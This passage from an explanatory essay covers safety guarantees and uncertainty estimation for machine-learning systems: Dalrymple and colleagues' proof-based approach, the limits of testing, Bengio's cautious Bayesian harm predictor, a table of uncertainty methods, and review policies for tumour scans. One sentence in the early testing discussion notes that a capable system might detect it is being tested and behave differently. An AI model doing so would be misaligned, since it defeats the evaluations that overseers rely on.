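Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence. If a vehicle drives a million miles without a failure, they say, one might conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. The earlier formula gives this conclusion only 63% confidence. At 95% confidence, one can claim only that the vehicle fails less than three times per million miles. The conclusion also assumes that road conditions stay the same, and they note that people may drive more aggressively around automated vehicles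 after getting used to them.

Testing more capable systems has two further problems. An adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs, and a system might detect that it is being tested and behave differently. In either case, the test inputs no longer represent the inputs the system will meet in use, so the number of failures in testing no longer indicates how often it will fail.

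Dalrymple and colleagues draw an encouraging comparison with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better structural theory helped reduce the rate to below 0.4% per decade. But engineers can measure the strength of steel and calculate the load on a beam, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that terms such as "harm" and "cause" are hard to define formally. Their definition also requires the world model to include every future effect that matters for safety.

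With a formal proof, we therefore need to estimate how often the world model is wrong instead of how often the system fails. This is progress if the model rests on well-tested physics. But if the model is a neural network trained on data, its rare errors are as hard to count as those of the original system. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest making the world model conservative, so that it allows for more outcomes than can really occur. Like assuming a large Lipschitz constant, this makes the guarantee more credible but rules out more safe actions.

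EASA considers formal methods promising for checking robustness, but it says in its 2024 paper that they appear to be limited to local evaluations. Rudner and Toner (2024) argue in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that no one can currently give mathematical guarantees for uncertainty estimates without unrealistic assumptions, so the best option is to develop methods that do well on carefully designed tests. But for failures as rare as those in aviation, such tests would require too many trials to be practical.

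Dalrymple and colleagues mention that two redundant components that fail independently, each at a rate of 1/n, have a combined failure rate of 1/n². One possible application they give is an ensemble of different models that detects malicious inputs. Butler and Finelli's objection applies here. EASA asks applicants who rely on redundancy to take particular care that the expected improvement is real, for example by checking that the errors are uncorrelated.

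### A cautious Bayesian predictor

In 2024, Bengio and colleagues proposed bounding the probability of harm with a Bayesian predictor that uses many hypotheses about the world. Before the system acts, the predictor searches for a still-plausible hypothesis under which the action would be dangerous, and blocks the action if it finds one.

A simplified version shows where the guarantee comes from. We give each hypothesis a prior probability and update it with data by Bayes' rule. If the true hypothesis is one of them, the ratio of its prior to its posterior is at most 1 on average over the datasets it could produce. By Markov's inequality, this ratio exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ, and a related inequality extends this bound to all times at once. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its prior.

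The predictor keeps every hypothesis that passes this test and outputs the highest probability of harm that any of them gives. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm is at most this value.

Suppose δ = 0.05, and under one hypothesis a drug has a 20% chance of harming a patient, while under all the others the risk is practically zero. The dangerous hypothesis had a prior probability of 1%, and the data have reduced its probability to 0.1%. The cut-off is 0.05 × 1% = 0.05%, which is below 0.1%, so the hypothesis still counts and the reported bound is 20%. The ordinary Bayesian average of the risk is 0.1% × 20% = 0.02%.

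An ensemble would probably give no warning here. Even if its five networks were exact draws from the posterior, there would be only a 0.5% chance that any of them represented the dangerous hypothesis. Otherwise, all five would predict that the drug is safe.

If the prior is right, acting on the average of 0.02% gives better results over many decisions than acting on the cautious bound, because the cautious predictor also blocks many harmless actions. When the list of hypotheses is long, at least one plausible hypothesis may predict harm from almost any action.

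The guarantee also depends on assumptions that today's neural networks do not meet. The true hypothesis has to be on the list, so the model cannot be misspecified, and the posterior has to be exact. Rudner and Toner point out that approximating the posterior loses any guarantee exact inference would have provided. The predictor must also find the most dangerous plausible hypothesis, which an incomplete search could miss.

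### The methods side by side

| | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble | Split conformal prediction | Kernel and Lipschitz bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proven promise about errors | No coverage guarantee | No coverage guarantee; for convex losses, averaging does no worse than the members' average | Stated coverage on average over new cases | Error within the bound at every input at once, with probability at least 1 − δ |
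| Main assumptions | None known that would give coverage for ordinary networks | Same as for dropout | New cases exchangeable with the calibration data | A known limit on how fast or how intricately the true function varies, and known limits on the noise |
| Extra labelled data | None | None | A calibration set, larger for rarer misses | None held out, but the training data must be dense near new inputs |
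| Computation | One training run, many passes per prediction | Typically five training runs and five passes per prediction | Small, beyond that of the underlying model | For kernels, standard methods grow with the cube of the number of examples; some Lipschitz bounds need a special network |
| Width | Depends on dropout rate and network size; can be too narrow or too wide | Depends on training randomness and any noise estimate; can be too narrow or too wide | Set by actual errors on the calibration data | Often very wide, especially with many input variables |
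| Under distribution shift | Coverage can fall sharply | Coverage can fall sharply, though often less than for dropout on corrupted images | Guarantee lost unless the method corrects for the shift | Guarantee remains if the assumptions also hold for the new inputs; width grows away from the data |

No column is best for every purpose. Rudner and Toner criticise standard conformal prediction because its assumptions fail in the applications where models are most likely to go wrong. This objection is fair for a self-driving car that encounters snow for the first time, but less so for a laboratory that processes similar samples every day and recalibrates regularly.

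A guarantee based on a false assumption can be more dangerous than no guarantee, because it gives people less reason to check the predictions. The bounds that Ataei and colleagues computed with too small a Lipschitz constant are an example. A correct guarantee can be useless because its bound is too wide. If the bound on every tumour volume is ± 50 cm³, the hospital will send every scan to a radiologist, as it would have done without the network.

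### When an unguaranteed spread is enough

Decisions that depend only on ranking need much less than a guarantee. Suppose the hospital has 10,000 scans, 50 of them with large errors, and enough radiologists to review only 2,000. Reviewing 2,000 scans at random would find about 10 of the errors. If the 2,000 scans with the largest spreads contain 60% of the errors, reviewing those instead finds 30 and saves an expected $2 million. The hospital can measure this benefit on past scans.

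The 8,000 unreviewed scans still contain 20 large errors, or one in 400, which is five times the break-even rate. Using the spread to choose scans made better use of a limited number of reviews, but we can't conclude from it that the remaining scans are safe to leave unreviewed. Ensembles tend to miss errors that their members share, so a small spread is only weak evidence that a scan doesn't need review, even though a large spread is a good reason to review one.

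Choosing which examples to label is another use where mistakes have fairly minor consequences, since a poor ranking wastes some labelling effort but harms no one directly. Comparing the ranking with random selection still makes sense, because selection by dropout variance did much worse than random selection for the one-hidden-layer network in the ship-engine experiment.

Rudner and Toner similarly consider ensemble estimates good enough for some uses, but not where a user must be able to rely on the system to detect when it is likely to fail. Jiménez and colleagues allow high-stakes use of epistemic uncertainty estimates only if users fully understand their limitations and developers acknowledge them. Because understanding the limitations doesn't remove them, a high-stakes system also needs safeguards that work when the spread is small but the prediction is wrong.

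One such safeguard is to review a random sample of the scans marked as safe based on their spread. If one in 100 of these has a large error, reviewers will find the first after about 100 reviews on average. The reviews also slowly build up the evidence needed to do without them. If the hospital reviewed one in every 100 scans marked as safe, it would need about 600,000 such scans to collect the required 5,990 error-free cases, and it would have to restart the count whenever the network or the scanner changed.
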